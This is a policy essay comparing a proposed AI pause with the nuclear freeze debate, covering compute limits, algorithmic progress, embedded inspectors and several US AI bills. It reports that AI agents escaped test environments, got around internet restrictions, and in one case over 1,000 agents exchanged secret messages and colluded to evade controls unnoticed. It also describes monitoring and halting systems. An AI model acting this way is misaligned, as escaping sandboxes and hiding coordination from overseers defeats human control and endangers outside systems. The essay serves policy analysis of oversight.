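A fixed limit of 10²⁶ would therefore fail in two ways. Developers who obeyed it would still get better models every year, so it would slow them without stopping them. The equipment needed to match the original model would also shrink from a large industrial site to a few racks. After two years, matching that model would take fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' scheme covers.

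Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but the lower it goes, the more ordinary businesses and universities they would have to inspect. Progress of sixfold a year would cancel out Anthropic's tenfold reduction in about 15 months. If talks took seven years, about as long as SALT II, a limit set on the first day would be out of date by a factor of about 280,000 by the last. Nobody knows whether progress could continue at that rate for so long, but a treaty would clearly need a quick way to change its limit.

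The pseudonymous commenter backslashN thought Kaplan's figure was really bad news for most proposed international agreements, including Plan A, the other durable regime that Larsen and Dean suggest. Under Plan A, developers would share their algorithmic advances openly, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough for a frontier model, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to do so. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause under it therefore could not last as long.

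Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covered most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, and Anthropic's largest may well have used more. If the first version of Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the new methods of 2026 cut the computing needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10²⁶. That correction is fair, but it only delays the problem. If the computing needed fell by a factor of three each year, the number of chips in the table would drop from 32,000 to about 3,600 after two years and 1,200 after three.

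A better reply is that algorithmic progress depends on computing power too. Researchers have to test their ideas, and many tests need a lot of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that AI's own share is below half, because much of the acceleration came from the extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers, and concludes that this favours limits on research computing.

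By this formula, a company that cut its research computing from 66 percent of the total to 15 percent, with the same labour, would progress about half as fast. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would become about 2.5-fold. After two years, developers would be about six times as efficient as at the start, instead of 36 times.

This is the most promising answer to the objection, because it restricts the research that would otherwise undermine the limit. But progress would return to its old rate if research labour grew 3.4-fold. Dean and Larsen would count the chips that run AI systems doing research towards the cap, which helps, but better systems would get more done on the same chips. A cap set as a share of computing power would also allow more research computing as companies bought more chips, so it would need to come with a limit on the total. Westover and Sheffield treat research that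 uses little computing power as negligible, which is reasonable now but would leave a serious gap if AI systems became good at finding improvements without large experiments.

Some researchers would measure the model itself instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Developers would promise not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit does not loosen when training needs less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks this is much better than a limit on compute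 alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

But a perplexity limit can miss progress too. Kaplan noted that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit as one part of a slowdown but think developers could get around it. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. Inspectors would also need access to the model, and they would need to know that the developer had not kept a better one elsewhere.

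### Inspectors inside willing companies

OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a leading company can stop work on its most capable models. On 20 September, an AI agent assigned to look up information in a test environment got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models, and stopped running them with access to outside tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the second such pause in three months. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

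OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the tracking system fails. Such a system would be very useful to an inspector, because it already keeps much of the record that a treaty would require.

The pause provides much less evidence about verification. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running throughout, so an outside observer of the data centres would probably not have noticed much. The public learned of the pause because OpenAI announced it. Even the victims of an AI incident may not detect it. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests that summer, it found three cases in which models had escaped from test environments into outside systems. Two affected companies did not notice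 until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

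The writer SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. A bank supervisor also has legal powers, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it.

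METR's first large report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives some support to each side. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, and could say where Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. This is more independence than Gyges's description suggests. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access alone did not settle every question.

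This would be a much bigger problem between rival states. METR's staff could at least see the evidence, and Anthropic trusted them not to pass it to a competitor. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American in a Chinese one, would work for the competitor. At the Votkinsk missile plant, the American and Soviet governments dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on how the X-ray machine would work. The closest equivalent for AI is the secured computer that repeats part of a training run and reports only whether the result matched, but nobody has yet shown that it would work against a government trying to cheat.

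## Would an AI pause fix a lead or displace better policy?

Even a perfectly verified pause could help one country more than another. In the 1980s, American critics of the nuclear freeze thought the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it ahead. American critics of an AI pause think the United States is ahead and worry that it would lose its lead.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long wanted a federal AI agency, was open to a temporary pause but called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind" (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* compared Sanders's proposals with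 unilateral disarmament, and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* objected that China is not slowing down.

None of the three mentions the nuclear freeze, but comparing the bill with it helps show what is wrong with the bill. In 1979 Forsberg told peace groups to stop asking the United States to disarm alone and instead make the same demand of both superpowers. Sanders has called for a global pause, but his bill would stop American companies at once and make an international agreement only an aim of US policy.

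Some heads of AI companies have asked for the condition Forsberg insisted on. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

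### Who gains depends on the terms

If both countries stopped where they are, China would stay in second place. The Soviet government rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964 because it would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and the Chinese government could reasonably make the same objection now. The same pause terms can't both keep China behind and let it catch up, because China can catch up only if its developers are free to continue.

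The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The table assumes a six-month gap and a one-year pause.

| Terms of the pause | Position after a year |
|---|---|
| Only the United States stops | China is six months ahead |
| Only the United States stops, and China progresses at half speed | The two are level |
| Both stop where they are | The United States is still six months ahead |
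| Both may continue up to the level of today's best American model | The two have been level for six months |

The first row is probably too pessimistic about the United States' position. Copying methods that others have shown to work is easier than discovering new ones, so Chinese developers might slow down once they caught up.

Chinese developers also need chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

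If all Chinese developers slowed down by that much, a six-month American lead would last a year under a unilateral pause instead of six months. One company's forecast of its worst case is not strong evidence about a whole industry, and a longer wait between releases doesn't necessarily mean that progress is half as fast. But the forecast suggests that the United States has some control over how quickly China could catch up, which critics of a pause tend to leave out.

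The chip rule also makes a mutual pause harder to negotiate. Chinese leaders would be agreeing to stop while behind and while the United States was restricting the equipment they needed to catch up. They would probably prefer the common ceiling in the last row. Under that ceiling, the United States would lose its lead, but China could not overtake it without breaking the agreement. American negotiators could offer to relax the chip rule in return for Chinese limits, though this would leave China with more computing power if the agreement collapsed.

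The Washington Examiner's point about China doesn't settle whether a mutual pause is possible, because a government that expects its rival to continue has good reason to continue too. The Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s while negotiating over them, but it eventually agreed to destroy them all.

Other writers have used the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as the nuclear precedent. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, called in Foreign Affairs for an AI equivalent and for joint safety principles with China. The Washington Free Beacon replied that the treaty was ratified when there were five recognised nuclear powers, and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. It credited other countries' restraint mostly to American security guarantees.

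The guarantees mattered, but four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is not an obvious failure. A bigger problem with the precedent is that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons and asked all others to go without them. China would be unlikely to accept an AI version that similarly kept it behind the leaders.

### What companies could store up during a pause

Critics of the freeze worried about breakout, which could also follow an AI pause. Developers could prepare for the end of a pause by continuing to buy chips and by finding better training methods without yet using them in a large model. When the pause ended, a developer could combine both in one very large training run.

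The next table shows how much the stock of chips could grow and training methods could improve in two years. It assumes that the stock doubles each year, and that better methods make training six times as efficient each year if research continues at full speed, or 2.5 times if the pause restricts researchers' computing power. The last column compares the largest possible training run with the largest one before the pause.

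| What continues during the pause | Gain from methods | Gain from chips | Largest run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buying chips | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Restricted research | 6 | 1 | 6 times |
| Restricted research and buying chips | 6 | 4 | 25 times |
| Full-speed research and buying chips | 36 | 4 | 144 times |

Developers would have made the full 144-fold gain even without a pause, so a pause doesn't create extra capability. The danger is that the gain would arrive all at once. Without a pause, developers would train several models along the way and might discover a new problem in a weaker model before they built a stronger one. How much this matters depends on whether problems in weaker models give useful warning about stronger ones.

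A breakout from an AI pause could also be faster than one from a nuclear freeze. The Soviet Union would have had to build missiles, whereas AI companies would already be running chips for customers and could switch them to training. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about three days. It would be hard to use so many chips efficiently in one run, but the job would still take days or weeks. A rival government might not find out until the model was finished.

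Limits on hardware are the best answer to a breakout. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a separate bill that would stop related exports and the construction of more AI computing power in the United States. In the table, a halt to new chips cuts the gain under restricted research from 25-fold to sixfold. But if only the United States halted, other countries could build up their own stocks, and companies would keep the chips they already have.

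If a pause ends in an orderly way, gradual release is a better way to handle the backlog. Regulators could triple the limit every three months and have outsiders test the new models before each further increase. A 25-fold backlog would then take nine months to use up, and a 144-fold backlog would take 15. Researchers would have time to study the intermediate models, but gradual release wouldn't help against a country that had decided to break the agreement.

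The Sanders–Casar pause would have no fixed end date. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would not know the exact date, but they would expect the pause to end and could buy chips in the meantime. Senators who wanted a longer pause could delay officials' appointments, and a president who wanted a shorter one could rush through weak rules.

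Marcus preferred Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more capable general systems only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. He liked it because it would give companies something to work towards. It would also avoid a single date on which everyone could start again. But companies could still accumulate chips and methods while they waited for approval, so the rule would also need limits on hardware or on the size of each step.

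### The ban and its rivals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several other AI bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three serious ones: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would impose an immediate general pause.

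| Bill | What it would stop | Who would inspect | What would need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced development until rules exist | A new department | Companies that build or sell advanced AI |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that look unacceptably dangerous; possibly capability growth above a set rate | Government evaluators inside companies | Models would have to meet federal safety standards |
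| MONITOR Act | The release of advanced models without approval | Independent organisations | Each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Models the government judges dangerous | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

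The bill would also ban developing, funding, deploying or possessing any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that one of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said in their press release that today's models can already automate such research. Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already have. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

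This is a strong objection to the wording. Forsberg's freeze would have let both superpowers keep every warhead they had, whereas this bill, read literally, would take away existing models. Sanders and Casar could fix the wording by limiting the traits to systems more capable than those now in use, but they would then have to define "more capable".

The bill has supporters inside the companies it would restrict. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe.

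Of the three narrower bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would avoid much of the backlog that builds up during a complete halt.

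Their main criticism is that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If training methods improve sixfold a year, developers would by then need only about a fifteenth as much computing power to match today's models. If Congress wrote a limit into the law as a number of operations, it would be badly out of date before it applied, so it makes sense to let CAISI set the limits later.

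Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports the act because it has clear rules and outside checks and leaves room for states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Before he introduced MONITOR, Schiff argued for monitors within the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He called truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

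The first version of FRONTIER, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, relied on outside auditors. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that the government would license the auditors and that companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which supported the bill, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and freeze them in place. He preferred competing auditors who answer for what happens in practice. This is a fair objection to a fixed definition of superintelligence, but competition could reward the auditors who are easiest to satisfy.

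### Has the demand for a ban helped or hurt the other bills?

Arms controllers feared that the freeze would distract from SALT II, a treaty that both governments had already signed. Nothing in the AI debate is as close to completion. The narrower bills were also in trouble before the ban could have affected them much. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Sanders and Casar had announced their proposed ban only two weeks earlier and did not introduce the bill until 23 September.

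The Senate was no quicker. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three competing approaches, none with a timetable for a vote: Kennedy's kill switch, Sanders's ban and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. The same day, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their safety bill. The Associated Press noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight and that Congress had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. Trump's resistance and Congress's disagreements are simpler explanations for the delay than competition from a bill with little chance of passing.

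The narrower bills have become stronger since then. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the ban, two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams described as a plan for voluntary guidelines. Three months later, all three leading bills would let the government block models. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to Policy Gradients. The revised version and the two competing bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

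Several things other than the ban contributed to this. AI agents had escaped from test environments, AI company staff had asked for government action, and the Democrats had won control of Congress in November. The ban may also have helped, since a radical demand can make a moderate one look reasonable. The build-down may have benefited from the freeze in the same way.

In explaining the legislation, Beyer cited recent AI incidents and a growing number of expert warnings. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. Neither sponsor credited the ban. White House memos show officials reacting to the freeze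 movement, but there is no comparable evidence yet for AI.

Calls for a ban may have made Republican votes harder to get by encouraging Democrats to ask for more. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the stronger FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. But it is at least as likely that he objected to losing the federal override of state laws, which had been part of his plan from the start.

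Casar has since moved towards a narrower bill. In November he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this could be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. The freeze campaign also narrowed its demands, in December 1983, but to activities that were fairly easy to monitor. Casar has chosen research, which is about the hardest part of AI development to check, so his bill may be easier to pass than the full ban but would be harder to enforce.

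### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The US government was the only American buyer of nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop a missile program by refusing to fund it. AI companies raise their own money and sell to the public, so Congress would have to outlaw their work to stop it. The government would then have to defend that law in court against some of the richest companies in the world.

On the other hand, leaders of these companies have asked for limits. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models outgrow their safeguards. It is hard to imagine the manufacturers of the MX missile making such a promise. But the companies would decide for themselves when their models had outgrown their safeguards, and each has a reason to wait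 for its competitors to act first.

The freeze would also have saved money, whereas an AI pause would give up benefits. The Washington Examiner argues that new technology raises productivity and creates better-paid jobs. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have already used AI against Taiwanese government websites, and argues that no sane leader would give up advanced tools for defending against such attacks. A pause on new models would leave existing defences in place, so this argument is much stronger against a unilateral pause than against a mutual one. But any pause would deprive people of better medicines, software and other products, and the loss would grow each year.

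Diplomats negotiating an AI pause would have trouble defining equality. In 1982 the two sides argued about which aircraft to include, but both could count warheads and launchers. AI capability has no agreed unit. A country may be ahead in mathematics and behind in robotics, and whether a gap is "six months" depends on which tests one uses. Marcus thinks the Sanders–Casar bill is naive about this and would let authoritarian governments exploit the rules.

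Many critics of an AI ban also don't accept that superintelligence is a serious threat. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, whom Marcus quotes with approval, objected to banning things because of "hypothetical risks" while neglecting real ones. In the freeze debate, both sides knew what a warhead would do to a city, because nuclear bombs had already destroyed two. They disagreed about which policy made nuclear war less likely.

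Sanders's office answers by citing recent incidents. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems, but weaker evidence that a future system could overpower humanity, which the ban is meant to prevent. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have to persuade Congress before anyone has built one, without an example like Hiroshima, which supporters of the freeze could cite.
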